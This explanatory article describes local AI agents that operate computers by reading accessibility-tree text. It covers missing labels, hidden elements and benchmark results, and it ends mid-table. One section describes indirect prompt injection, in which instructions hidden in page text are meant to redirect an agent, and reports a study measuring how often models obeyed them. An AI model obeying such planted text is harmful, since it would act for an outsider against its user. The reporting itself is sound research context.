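# Local language models that read screen text and act on a computer: why they are unreliable and why this is hard to fix

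## What is a local agent that reads screen text, and how does it work?

A computer-use agent is a program in which a language model operates software step by step through its user interface, clicking buttons and filling in fields much as a person would. In a local agent that reads screen text, the model runs on the user's own machine and receives the screen as a text list of the buttons, menus and fields in a window, each with its label. The model replies with an action, such as a click on one of the listed buttons, and ordinary software carries it out. The best-known computer-use agents instead work from pictures of the screen and run on large models in a company's data centre.

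### The accessibility tree

The text comes from the accessibility tree, a technology much older than language models. Blind people usually work with a computer through a screen reader, a program such as NVDA, JAWS or VoiceOver. A screen reader can do little with a picture of a grey rectangle; it needs the information that the rectangle is a button labelled "Save" that can't currently be pressed. Operating systems and browsers supply this information in the accessibility tree. W3C's *Core Accessibility API Mappings 1.2* (2022), a draft from the consortium that writes the web's standards, defines it as a tree of objects representing the structure of the interface. Each item in the tree is an element, such as a push button, a check box, or a container with other elements inside it.

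An element's role is what kind of thing it is, such as a button, a link or a list. Its accessible name is the text a screen reader uses to announce it. In an example from MDN's *Accessibility tree*, a link with the text "Read more" has those words as its name. An element's state is whatever can change about it, such as whether it is checked, expanded or enabled. Some elements also have a value. In the mood-tracking form in List Apart's *Semantics to Screen Readers*, a slider takes its name from the question beside it and has a current value of 5, a minimum of 1 and a maximum of 10. All this depends on the developer labelling elements properly, and a name may be missing.

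On Windows, programs can read the tree through UI Automation. Microsoft's *UI Automation Overview* describes it as a framework for screen readers and automated test scripts, with the desktop as the root of the tree. It also hides differences between programming toolkits. For example, a button's text is its "Content" in one Microsoft toolkit and its "Caption" in an older one, but the reading program receives both as "Name". macOS has the Accessibility API, which dates from OS X 10.2. According to Apple's *Accessibility Programming Guide for OS X*, standard controls support it without extra work, but developers who draw their own controls have to add the support themselves. On Linux desktops, programs publish their elements through an interface named ATK, and a desktop service, AT-SPI, collects the information and passes it to programs that request it. Browsers build a tree from each web page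 and pass it to the platform's interface. Browser-automation tools can also read that tree directly.

An agent can use the tree to act as well as to read, because elements come with the operations they support. Microsoft calls a group of such operations a control pattern. A combo box has at least two, one for expanding and collapsing the list and one for selecting an item from it. A List Apart describes what happens when a screen-reader user presses a button on a web page. The screen reader calls a method that invokes the button, the accessibility interface forwards the call to the browser, and the browser raises a click event, as it would for a mouse click. An agent makes the same call in place of the screen reader.

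The agent reads the accessibility tree, not the speech or braille that a screen reader makes from it. In an example from W3C's *Important Terms* (2014), a button's accessible name is "OK", but one screen reader may speak "push-button OK" and another "OK button". Speech also arrives a piece at a time. *Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026), a three-week study of eight blind people using an agent, describes screen-reader use as largely sequential and keyboard-driven. An agent, by contrast, can take in a whole window at once.

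### The model and the harness

A local model is a language model with public weights that is small enough to run on a personal computer. The weights are the numbers set by training, and the memory needed to hold them usually limits how large a model the computer can run. At 16 bits each, 27 billion weights take up 54 gigabytes. Quantisation stores the weights in fewer bits, which loses some precision. At four bits each, the same model needs about 13.5 gigabytes. TechSpot's *Perplexity and Nvidia launch "Portable Computer"* reported in August 2026 that a new local agent with models of up to 27 billion weights required a graphics card with at least 24 gigabytes of memory.

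Models read and write tokens, fragments of text that are often a short word or part of a longer one. The context window is the number of tokens a model can handle at once. The instructions, the user's goal, the record of earlier steps and the description of the screen must all fit into it. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025), an account of a year spent running a commercial browser agent on cloud models, puts one page description at 10,000 tokens. Software that kept every description would have accumulated more than 200,000 tokens after 20 actions. *HobbyLM* (Ganesan, Hariharan and Prabhurajhan, 2026) describes a text-only Windows agent built on a model with 500 million parameters, or weights. The model's context window is 2,048 tokens, so the description of the screen is limited to 45 elements.

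A language model only turns text into more text, so it cannot click anything itself. The software around it, called the harness, describes the screen, carries out actions and keeps the history. Some developers divide this software further. In Cua's design, the harness handles the model and the loop, while a separate driver turns each proposed step into an observation or an action on the real desktop.

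### One cycle

Each cycle begins with a snapshot: the harness asks the platform's interface for the elements of a window and writes them out as text, usually one to a line. Vardanyan shows how compact this can be. A single field in a web form, labelled "Total Weight (kg)", took more than 100 lines of HTML, the markup language of web pages. In the snapshot the field takes one entry. Without its description, that entry is:

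```
ref=39 textbox "Total Weight (kg) Required question" focusable focused required
```

The number at the start is the element reference, the label by which the model indicates which element it is acting on. Then come the role, the accessible name and the states. To fill in the field, the model outputs a short call:

```
type({ ref: 39, text: "Hello World!" })
```

There is no common format for presenting screen elements as text. *Snapshots*, a documentation page for Microsoft's browser-automation toolkit Playwright, shows lines such as `- textbox "What needs to be done?" [ref=e5]`. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026), a Windows prototype that supports local models, gives each element an identifier such as A2, followed by its role, name, value and position on the screen. Ganesan and colleagues put the role in square brackets, then the name in quotation marks and the state in parentheses. *MCP-Driven Accessibility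 Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* (2026) objects that every framework extracts and writes out the tree in its own way, and proposes a shared layer. For now, a model trained on one notation may have to read another when its user changes tools.

A raw snapshot is often too long, so the harness shortens it. Playwright can limit the depth of the tree, return only one branch, or search for a phrase and return the matching lines with some surrounding text. Vardanyan's harness caps the snapshot at 50,000 characters and marks each cut so that the model can request the missing range. It also uses a second, cheaper model to pick out the parts relevant to the task, which reduced the main model's input from 10,000 tokens per step to between 500 and 1,000. The main model sometimes had to request content the cheaper one had removed, and the number of calls rose by 34%, but the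 total cost still fell by 57%. Both models ran in the cloud (GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), so the saving in money doesn't carry over to a local agent. A local agent would still benefit from the shorter input, but the user's own hardware would have to run the second model too.

Next the harness assembles the prompt. Vardanyan puts the parts that change least first, so the fixed instructions come before the history and the current snapshot comes last. This order lets the software that runs the language model reuse its work on the unchanged beginning of the prompt. The prompt keeps only the latest snapshot, along with short notes on older steps that the model writes as it works, for example that a form went through and what the order number was. After 15 actions, a full record had grown past 43,000 tokens, while the compressed one had levelled off at about 12,600. However, anything the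 model didn't note down is lost once the page changes.

The harness must then parse the model's output and check that it is a well-formed command, that the action is allowed and that the referenced element exists. Thota's prototype accepts only one action at a time from a list of ten, including click, drag, type, replace text and press a key. This is meant to keep the model from writing a long script based on guesses and to make it read the screen again after every step. Vardanyan allows batches of actions. On a form with 28 fields, batching cut the number of calls from 38 to 10, but the model could not read the page again between one field and the next.

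To carry out the action, the harness finds the element the reference points to and calls the matching operation. According to Cua, this is Invoke in UI Automation on Windows, AXPerformAction on macOS, and an AT-SPI action on Linux. If that fails, Cua's driver can click a point on the screen instead.

Finally, the harness takes a new snapshot, and the old references expire. Vardanyan explains that they must, because reference 10 may belong to a "Cancel" button in one snapshot and to a "Delete" button after the page redraws itself. His references therefore include a version, as in 1:10, and the harness refuses any action with an outdated version. Playwright's tools return an error for an outdated reference and suggest taking a new snapshot. The cycle repeats until the model outputs a command to finish. Thota includes finishing among the model's actions because a model without it may keep retyping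 or revising text that is already in place.

### A setting in a dialog

Suppose the user's goal is "save my work automatically every 5 minutes", and the agent has already opened the right dialog in a word processor. The dialog is invented, and the notation is close to Playwright's. The harness puts this snapshot into the prompt:

```
- dialog "Preferences" [ref=e1]:
  - tab "General" [ref=e2]
  - tab "Saving" [selected] [ref=e3]
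  - checkbox "Save automatically" [ref=e4]
  - spinbutton "Minutes between saves" [disabled] [ref=e5]: "10"
  - button "Apply" [disabled] [ref=e6]
  - button "Cancel" [ref=e7]
```

The field for the minutes (a "spinbutton" is a number field with small arrows) is disabled, so typing into it would achieve nothing yet. The check box has to come first, and a competent model outputs:

```
{"action": "click", "target": "e4"}
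```

The harness looks up e4, invokes the check box through the accessibility interface and takes the next snapshot:

```
- dialog "Preferences" [ref=e1]:
  - tab "General" [ref=e2]
  - tab "Saving" [selected] [ref=e3]
  - checkbox "Save automatically" [checked] [ref=e4]
  - spinbutton "Minutes between saves" [ref=e5]: "10"
  - button "Apply" [ref=e6]
  - button "Cancel" [ref=e7]
```

Three lines have changed: the box is checked, and the number field and the Apply button are now available. On its second turn the model replaces the text in e5 with "5", and the next snapshot shows "5" at the end of that line. The dialog now matches the goal exactly, but the word processor still isn't saving anything. The change takes effect only at the commit, the step that makes it final. In this dialog that step is clicking Apply, so on its third turn the model clicks e6. In the next snapshot the button is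 disabled again, which in this program means that no change is waiting. On its fourth turn the model outputs the command to finish.

The agent calls the model four times to do something a person does in a few seconds, and each call depends on the model reading the latest snapshot correctly.

### Why people want this design, and where to get it

Privacy is one reason to use a local model, since a snapshot of a mail program contains the mail, and that text can stay on the machine. In the study by Kodandaram and colleagues, some participants kept banking, passwords and personal documents away from an agent that ran on GPT-5, a cloud model, though doubts about its competence could also explain this. A local model also has no per-token fees and can work offline. Voorhees (2026), in *Perplexity Computer's Local-First Approach to Agents*, reports all three benefits for a product launched in October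 2026, along with a recommendation of at least 36 gigabytes of memory. That product runs code and tools, and nothing in the report suggests that it reads the accessibility tree, but the reasons for running locally are the same.

Reading text is useful on small machines because it works with models that cannot process images. But text can take more tokens than an image. Nous Research's *Computer Use*, the manual for a desktop agent, counts a screenshot as about 1,500 tokens, far fewer than one of Vardanyan's untrimmed text snapshots.

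That agent, Hermes, is one of several tools available in 2026. It controls desktop programs on macOS, Windows and Linux through each system's own accessibility interface, and it works with open models running locally. For models without vision, it has a mode that sends only the accessibility tree, a combination Nous Research marks "degraded" in its table of supported models. Orca's *Computer use* documents a command-line tool for agents, unrelated to the Linux screen reader of the same name. The tool returns the accessibility tree with a screenshot unless the caller asks for no image. Cua's driver, which Hermes uses, has a similar option. Playwright MCP, which controls browsers, is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard by which language models call outside tools. It sends text by default and requires no vision model. Desktop tools mostly include screenshots unless the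 caller asks for text alone.

### Text-only, screenshot-only and mixed agents

A text-only agent receives the snapshot but no image. A screenshot-only agent receives an image of the screen and acts by coordinates, such as clicking 850 pixels from the left and 45 from the top. *Tactile* (2026) calls this kind of control the dominant design for many agents.

Mixed agents use both text and images. *Tactile* describes one that tries the accessibility tree first, then text recognised in the screenshot, and then the image itself. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends snapshots for ordinary pages, and coordinates for maps, image editors and other content that a program draws directly onto the screen. It is disputed whether text or images make an agent more reliable, and the labels in published studies can mislead readers about which an agent used. The agent that Kodandaram and colleagues tested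 had blind users and acted through UI Automation, but it received both the tree and a screenshot at every step, so its results are those of a mixed agent.

Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues (2026), in *A11y-CUA Dataset*, restricted an agent to the keyboard to approximate how screen-reader users work. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, a cloud model, the agent completed 78.3% of 60 everyday tasks under normal conditions and 41.7% with the keyboard alone. It saw screenshots in both conditions, so the lower figure reflects the loss of the mouse rather than the performance of an agent that works like a screen reader.

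## What is missing or wrong in the text the agent reads?

Every line of the snapshot of the invented Preferences dialog had the right role, name and state, but in real programs these are often missing or wrong. Developers supply this information for screen readers, which few of their users run, so a button can go without a name for years before anyone complains. An agent that reads the accessibility tree gets the same incomplete or incorrect information.

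### How many elements lack a name

The largest recent count is from *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), which parsed 17.4 million elements in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train and test computer-use agents. Rico (2017) has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl (2024) records people carrying out written instructions on a phone. The study used half of AndroidControl's files, with 7,623 demonstrations and 49,822 screens.

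On Android, a developer can give an element a content description, a short text for a screen reader to speak when the element shows no text of its own. Not every element needs one. The study applied this rule:

```
needs a description = is not exempt
                      and shows no text
                      and (is an image or is interactive)
```

Coverage is the share of elements that have a description, among those that need one. Containers don't need one because they only hold other elements, and embedded web pages are also exempt. An element counts as interactive if the user can tap or long-press it, or if it is a button or an input.

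| Elements needing a description | Rico, 2017 | AndroidControl, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Inputs | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics without text | 33.20% | 62.75% |

Inputs are text fields, checkboxes, switches and pickers, so the agent has the least information where it enters data. Many text fields have a hint, the grey text that disappears when someone types. Counting hints as names raises the newer figure for inputs to only 30.99%.

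These numbers make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. The tree doesn't show whether an image is decorative, so the numbers include some images that need no description. A screen reader can also take a name from an associated label or from text inside the element. A switch often sits next to text that explains it, and a model reading the whole screen receives that text too.

The study compares two datasets that differ in their choice of apps, method of capture and version of Android, so the table doesn't measure change over the seven years between them. AndroidControl's apps had to be suitable for demonstrations, and were probably better maintained to begin with. The percentages also don't apply to desktop programs, which are more complicated. *Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical Mac screen has 192 elements and a phone screen about 22.

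Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found a selection effect when they matched 26,205 taps in AndroidControl to the elements people had touched. Among tappable graphics without text, 70% of those touched had a description, compared with 61% of the others on the same screens. About 5.5 points of this 9-point gap arose because the tasks led people to screens with better-described icons. The other 3.5 points arose because people tended to touch the better-described icons on a given screen, perhaps because they could tell what those icons were for.

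The gap was slightly reversed across all elements needing a description, but that comparison is mostly between touched controls and images nobody can tap. An agent tested on these demonstrations therefore has to operate fewer nameless icons than the screens contain. Whether this inflates its score depends on how often real users need the untouched controls, which the study could not test.

Each year the accessibility organisation WebAIM runs an automated checker on the home pages of the million most popular websites. In 2025, it found that 34.2% of form inputs had no proper label (WebAIM, 2025). The check accepts a visible label tied to the field, so this figure comes closer than the Android one to counting inputs without any name. *Unpacking the WebAIM Million report* (Wissiak) gives the 2026 results. Unlabelled inputs were on 51% of home pages, up from 48.2% the year before. Links without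 text were on 46.3% and buttons without text on 30.6%, both up about a point.

WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* reports that the average number of errors per page rose from 51 to 56.1. Most of that rise doesn't matter to an agent that reads text, because it came from low-contrast text, which went from 29.6 instances per page to 34. All other errors together went from about 21 to 22. However, the survey covers only home pages, and the forms people would most like to delegate, such as checkouts and applications, are usually deeper in a site.

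Desktop programs have had less attention. Muryn and colleagues had people compare the accessibility trees of Mac programs with what was on the screen. They called a tree full if it included every visible element in the correct place and grouped the smaller ones sensibly. Of 99 popular free programs, 36.4% had a full tree, 45.9% a partial one and 17.7% none, or nothing beyond the buttons that close and resize the window. In a random sample of 452 programs, 29.4% had a full tree and 32.7% had none. Nobody checked the elements' names, so even a full tree could consist of unnamed buttons.

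For Windows and Linux, the only figures are older ones that *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) collects from studies of mouse pointing. One team could extract the outlines of about 22% of possible targets on Mac OS X and Linux. Another found 74% of on-screen targets through the Windows accessibility interface, and a third reached 67% precision with the Windows automation interface. These studies were about the position and size of targets. No one seems to have counted missing names in current Windows or Linux programs.

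### Missing, vague and repeated names

Many nameless elements are icons. Wissiak explains that developers put a picture inside a link or button and leave out the text because the design has no room for it. The snapshot then contains only a line such as `button [ref=e14]`, from which the agent can't tell whether the icon is a printer or a wastebasket.

Some developers, or their tools, enter a placeholder instead of a real description. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for descriptions that only named the type of element ("image", "button"), repeated its internal identifier, or consisted of a single character or a bare number. These made up 10.25% of the descriptions in Rico and 1.95% in AndroidControl. They searched using a list of keywords, so they would have missed fluent descriptions that were wrong.

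A name can also be too vague. In 2026, 15.2% of home pages had links such as "click here" or "more", with about five on each of those pages. Other names are clear but repeated. A page of search results may have twenty buttons named "Add to cart", and an automated checker would not flag any of them. *Contextual Associations Between Webpage Elements for Web Accessibility* (2026) describes the same difficulty for blind people who bring up a list of all the links on a page, where each name appears without its surroundings.

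An agent is better off because its snapshot usually includes the product's title a few lines above the button. It loses this advantage if the harness trims those lines to save space.

Names may also be in a different language from the request. Kodandaram and colleagues point out that a user may give commands in one language while the program's menus are in another, or use English menu names with a localised version of the program. They didn't test how much this matters.

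### Controls that never reach the tree

A developer who wants a control that looks different from the toolkit's standard ones may build it from generic parts, such as a table cell with code that responds to clicks. Muryn and colleagues list this as a common fault on macOS, where the user sees a button but the tree contains a cell. On the web, the control may not appear in the snapshot at all. For missing elements, one browser tool's instructions on skills.sh, a site that distributes instructions for AI agents, recommend turning on an extra option that adds the parts of a page that respond to clicks but aren't real buttons.

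Web developers can repair such controls with ARIA, extra markup that supplies a role, a name and states, but it is easy to get wrong. In WebAIM's 2025 survey, 35% of menus made with ARIA created barriers because they lacked other markup or behaviour that a menu needs. Pages with ARIA averaged 57 errors, compared with 27 for pages without it, although the pages that use ARIA are also more complex.

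Canvas-drawn content is a harder case because the browser or operating system treats the whole canvas, the blank area onto which maps, drawing programs and some document editors paint their contents, as a single element. The shapes, words or cells on it have no elements of their own unless the developer builds and maintains a second, invisible version of them. *Tactile* mentions custom views that expose a large container with nothing useful inside. Ben Akouche and colleagues note that a request for the control under the pointer sometimes returns its container, or the whole window.

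A remote desktop has the same problem on a larger scale. The remote computer has an accessibility tree, but the connection normally transmits only a picture of its screen. An agent on the user's machine therefore finds one window containing an image, however many programs are open on the remote computer. Running the harness on the remote computer would avoid this, if its owner allows it.

The text can also leave out most of a long list. Creating an element for each of 5,000 files is slow, so many programs create only the rows in view and perhaps a few beyond them. A snapshot of the folder might include only 30 files, with no sign that there are more. An agent looking for a file further down could report that it doesn't exist, when it should have scrolled or used the search box.

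Operating systems have gaps too. *DeskForge* (2026), which generates training data from Linux desktops, has to reconstruct some window controls from the window's geometry because the tree lacks them. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project to train open computer-use agents, found that some Mac system programs expose little information and added a detector that works from screenshots.

### Trees that exist only on request

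Sometimes a program can provide a good accessibility tree but hasn't built it yet. The best-documented case is Chromium, the open-source browser Chrome is based on. "Accessibility is off by default" in the part of the browser that lays out pages, according to Chromium's *Blink Accessibility*.

Chromium runs web pages in separate processes that, for security, aren't allowed to communicate with the operating system. The main browser process can, but it doesn't have the page's contents, so it has to keep its own copy of each page's accessibility tree, as Chromium's overview for developers explains. Most people run nothing that would read this copy, so to avoid slowing down, the browser makes one only if it detects assistive software or someone turns the feature on.

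Chromium does not always detect assistive software reliably. Chromium's *Content Accessibility Support* describes detection methods that differ by platform and may involve heuristics. The browser distinguishes screen readers from other tools, such as form fillers, and turns on an extended set of properties when it detects a screen reader. Background tabs get the new setting only when the user brings them into view. According to a comment in Chromium's source code, assistive software sometimes goes undetected until the user does something. An agent's first snapshot might therefore show the toolbar and an empty page, even though the next shows the full text, and a model that relied on the first would report that the page was blank.

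The same applies to many desktop programs, including Slack, Discord, Notion and Visual Studio Code, because they are web pages running inside a framework called Electron. Electron turns accessibility on when it detects a screen reader such as JAWS or VoiceOver. On macOS, other assistive software can turn it on by setting an attribute called AXManualAccessibility, according to Electron's documentation. If a harness's developer doesn't know about this attribute, the harness may find almost nothing in Slack.

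This is one of the easier faults to fix, because the harness can set the attribute, wait a moment and take another snapshot. Tools that control a browser directly, such as Playwright, don't depend on detection.

### Hidden elements and outdated states

A tree can also include elements that users can't see. Muryn and colleagues found that when a pop-up opens, the elements underneath often stay in the tree as if they were still visible, and that some elements remain in the tree after they disappear from the screen. In Rico, 48.7% of all elements had zero or negative area, so nobody could have seen them. Android still flagged 1,716 of these as visible, so a harness can't rely on the flag alone.

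To tell whether an element is visible, *DeskForge* has to check whether it has scrolled out of its container and whether another window or something within the program covers it. Even then, a harness shouldn't discard everything out of sight, because the task may require a button further down the page.

Web developers can make the opposite mistake with aria-hidden, an attribute that removes an element from the accessibility tree but leaves it on the screen. This is useful for decorative elements. Home pages averaged 18 of these attributes in 2025. If one ends up on a working button, mouse users won't notice, but the button will be missing from the text the agent reads.

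States can be out of date for two reasons, one of which is delay. A web page changes in its own process first, and Chromium updates its copy of the tree afterwards. If the harness takes its snapshot immediately after a click, a box that is already checked may still appear unchecked, though waiting usually solves this.

The accessibility tree can also be wrong because the developer of a custom control forgot to update its state. When the model clicks a switch, for example, the switch turns blue on the screen but stays off in the tree for as long as the program runs. A model that relies on the tree will treat the click as failed and click again, which turns the setting off.

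### Why developers leave the faults in place

When a button has no name, no error message appears, and the button still works for everyone who can see it. App ratings suggest that developers are under little pressure to fix this. In the Rico dataset, apps rated below 3.5 had descriptions on 19.38% of the elements that needed them, and apps rated above 4.5 had them on 17.61%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich infer that users don't notice these defects, or don't rate apps lower because of them. *Tolerating Inaccessibility* argues that organisations also find the effect on disabled people easy to overlook, and rank accessibility below other priorities.

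Fixing the faults also takes work. Ben Akouche and colleagues note that desktop developers have to write extra code to support accessibility, and that the amount varies between toolkits. Custom controls take the most work because they have no built-in accessibility support.

Websites written by AI have accessibility problems too. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (Huq, Haider and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents, running on four language models, by having them build 90 websites from ordinary requests that didn't mention accessibility. None of the sites was fully accessible. Part of that result comes from poor contrast, which occurred on all 90 sites but doesn't affect an agent that reads text. Some sites also had missing names and form labels, which do affect it.

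Yet 80 of the 90 sites did everything requested, and how well a site worked had no relation to how accessible it was. The coding agents often mentioned accessibility in their reasoning, but none of them ran a check for it. When the researchers added a set of accessibility instructions, the average accessibility score for 24 of the sites rose from 88 to 92, but the score for working functions fell by 19 points, a loss that a developer whose customers mostly use a mouse has little reason to accept.

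*AI accessibility tools miss major app barriers, study finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 78% of organisations surveyed by the software-testing company Applause used AI to improve accessibility. In the same research, more than half of the people who rely on assistive technology had run into an app that blocked them that year. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hope that agents will eventually give developers a commercial reason to improve accessibility. *MCP-Driven Accessibility Tree Standardization for AI-Powered Screen Reader Agents* proposes a common format for accessibility trees, but acknowledges that this would not be enough because it cannot supply missing names.

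### When the agent has to guess

Suppose the user asks the agent to archive a message, and the mail program's toolbar has three icons without names. The snapshot, again invented, would look like this:

```
- toolbar "Message" [ref=e20]:
  - button "Reply" [ref=e21]
  - button [ref=e22]
  - button [ref=e23]
  - button [ref=e24]
```

The three icons on the screen are a box, a wastebasket and a warning sign, but a text-only agent can't see them. The model may choose e22 because it has learned that mail programs often put "archive" before "delete". The harness will accept the command, since e22 exists and is a button. In the next snapshot, the message is gone from the inbox. Archiving it, deleting it or reporting it as spam would all have that result, so the model has little evidence of any mistake.

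A more careful agent could look for the same command in a menu, where it probably has a text label, or ask the user. It can also infer a missing label from the control's surroundings. *ScaleCUA* does this when preparing its Mac data, using nearby text and the control's position and role. This works well for a text field next to the word "Surname" but badly for a row of icons.

Researchers have not measured well how much this guessing hurts agents' performance. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found no link between the share of described elements on the first screen inside an app and the length of the demonstration, but the people in those demonstrations could see the icons. Muryn and colleagues offer more direct evidence. On their benchmark of Mac tasks, agents performed 2.2 times as well with trees that the team's software generated from screenshots as with the programs' own trees. Part of that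 difference presumably comes from missing elements and bad grouping rather than from names.

### Text planted to mislead the agent

Some of the text an agent reads is written to deceive it. The model receives the user's instructions and the contents of the screen as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell them apart. Anyone who can put text on a web page or in an email the agent reads can therefore try to give it instructions, an attack called indirect prompt injection.

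The agent may read text that the user has no chance of noticing. People see a page as the browser draws it, whereas a text reader takes words from the page's underlying structure. That structure can include text that is invisible on the screen, for example because it has the same colour as the background.

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and some additional sources, and confirmed about 15,400 planted instructions. About 87% were invisible to people. Most of these would not reach an agent that reads the accessibility tree, because they were in comments, metadata and other parts of a page that browsers never display. But about 2,700 were in the page's ordinary content and hidden only by how that content was drawn.

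The researchers then tested 100 of the instructions on 13 language models by asking them to summarise pages containing the instructions. The models obeyed 1.1% of the time when they read Playwright snapshots of the pages and 3.9% of the time when they read plain text. Small models obeyed 8% of the time on plain text and were also the most susceptible on snapshots, which is a concern for local agents. The models could only write summaries, so the test doesn't show how often a planted instruction would lead an agent to click something.

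## Does reading text make an agent more reliable than looking at screenshots?

An agent that looked at a screenshot could have seen which of the mail program's three unnamed icons was the wastebasket. But it would then have had to give the icon's coordinates, and early models were bad at this.

### The early scores

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides working copies of a shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, with 812 tasks to complete on them. An agent could receive a page as HTML, as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree. It could select an element by its coordinates or by a number printed in front of it, which makes selection a multiple-choice question. The best agent, running on GPT-4, completed 14.41% of the tasks, compared with 78.24% for people. *WebDS* (2025), which reuses that agent's design, describes it as reading accessibility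 trees, so the 14.41% measures performance with text, not with screenshots.

*OSWorld* (2024) compared reading text with looking at screenshots on 369 tasks in Linux programs such as LibreOffice, Thunderbird and GIMP. It also tested numbered marks. The harness uses the tree to draw a numbered box around each element in the screenshot, and the model chooses an element by replying with its number.

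| Model | Tree only | Screenshot only | Both | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.36% | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini-Pro-1.5 | 4.81% | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |

GPT-4o scored more than twice as high with text as with screenshots, and adding the screenshot to the text did not improve its score. Gemini did no better with text, although small differences are weak evidence here because one percentage point is fewer than four tasks. The best text-only score was GPT-4's 12.24%, while people completed 72.36% of the tasks. Two open models that read the accessibility tree, Mixtral-8x7B and Llama-3-70B, scored 2.98% and 1.61%.

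The tree in this test mostly helped the model aim the mouse. It listed each element's position and size, and the model still had to output mouse coordinates. In a sample of 550 failed runs by GPT-4V agents, more than 75% included inaccurate clicks.

Despite these scores, *OSWorld* argued that screenshots alone should be "the ultimate configuration in the long run". Some programs support the accessibility tree poorly, an agent watching a screen from outside can't get one, and a tree can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Developers of later benchmarks agreed, mainly because of the poor support. *OS-Omni* (2026) can supply the tree alone, but its published experiments use only screenshots, the one input available on every platform. *WindowsWorld* (2026) dropped text-only agents because the tree is often incomplete in visually dense professional programs. The large companies also chose screenshots.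 *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) classes Claude's and Gemini's computer-use agents as screenshot readers.

As a result, many of the newest scores reveal little about an agent that reads only text.

### One control at a time

A long task can fail in many places, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent's input caused the failure. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, August 2026) instead tests agents on single parts of web pages. It covers 97 types of component, such as date pickers, sliders and sortable tables, with 30 tasks for each, or 2,910 in all. GPT-5.2 Pro wrote the specifications and Claude Code built the pages, mostly from three widely used component libraries. A person then carried out every task twice to check that it worked and to set a baseline. The better attempt at each task took an average of 2.7 steps and 4.8 seconds.

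A program checks the committed result. For example, one page has three similar tables named Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter only the Invoices table to show late payments in euros, then press that table's Apply button. Choosing the right filters without pressing Apply counts as a failure.

The agents saw the pages and acted on them in four ways:

- **Tree:** a screenshot plus the accessibility tree, with actions by element reference.
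- **Numbered marks:** a screenshot with a number on each interactive element, with actions by number.
- **Coordinates:** a plain screenshot, with actions by coordinates.
- **Browser-Use:** a separate harness that supplies a screenshot and text from the page's underlying structure.

Each run had a limit of 20 steps. Browser-Use can carry out four actions per step, so it had up to 80 actions where the others had 20. These are the shares of tasks completed:

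| Model | Tree | Numbered marks | Coordinates | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6% | 87.1% | 85.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5% | 77.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.7% | 73.5% | 63.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 83.1% | 78.5% | 48.9% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 77.0% | 54.4% | 50.5% | 78.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | – | – | 12.6% | – |

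Every column includes a screenshot, even the one for the tree, so the study measures what the tree adds to a screenshot. It does not test text alone, so the 83.1% against 48.9% result is not evidence that text-only agents perform better than agents that use screenshots.

How much the tree adds depends on the model. GPT-5 mini gained 34.2 points over coordinates and Qwen3-VL-235B gained 26.5, while GPT-5.4 did slightly better without it. The column for numbered marks helps explain the gains, because marks remove the need to aim but don't supply the tree's text. GPT-5 mini got 29.6 of its 34.2 points from marks alone, so its main trouble was probably aiming. Qwen got only 3.9 of its 26.5 points that way, and the rest came with the text. The marks also cover parts of the picture, so the comparison doesn't perfectly separate the effect of aiming from that of the text.

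Aiming by coordinates can improve quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5 mini scored 48.9% using coordinates, and GPT-5.4 mini scored 77.1%. Using the tree, GPT-5.4 mini scored no better than GPT-5 mini. This is good evidence for developers who chose to build on screenshots.

The results are less encouraging for anyone running a model at home. Qwen3-VL-235B would need about 118 gigabytes for its weights even at four bits per weight. The only model in the table that fits on an ordinary computer is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which its developers trained to operate interfaces from screenshots. It ran in its own harness and hit the 20-step limit on 87% of tasks. Guan and colleagues didn't test any model of that size with the tree.

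The coordinate scores may be too low, because the GPT models ran through OpenAI's general chat interface instead of its computer-use tool and the screenshots showed no mouse pointer. The pages were also built from well-maintained component libraries, so their elements probably have better names and states than those on much of the web, which would favour the tree.

The differences between columns are too large to be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 278 tasks with four models, both by coordinates and through Browser-Use, no overall score changed by more than 1.4 points. Results on individual tasks were less stable. GPT-5 mini scored 52.5% by coordinates both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed from success to failure or the reverse.

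The tree also helped weak models solve tasks more directly. With the tree, GPT-5 mini solved 66.6% of the tasks in no more steps than the person had needed, compared with 19.0% when it used coordinates. All the agents were slow, however. Even the fastest combination, GPT-5.4 mini with numbered marks, took 3.7 times as long as a person on the tasks it solved.

### Sliders, drag and drop, editors and menus

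The next table averages six models, leaving out UI-TARS. It covers the five hardest and three easiest of the 14 families of components.

| Family | Tree | Numbered marks | Coordinates | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buttons, links, tabs, menu buttons | 96.1% | 89.9% | 83.1% | 97.3% |
| Dialogs, pop-ups and tooltips | 91.0% | 88.6% | 80.7% | 96.4% |
| Checkboxes, radio buttons, switches | 85.7% | 83.3% | 79.0% | 97.2% |
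| Date and time pickers | 76.2% | 65.8% | 59.4% | 83.4% |
| Folding panels, carousels, splitters | 76.0% | 64.1% | 68.3% | 80.1% |
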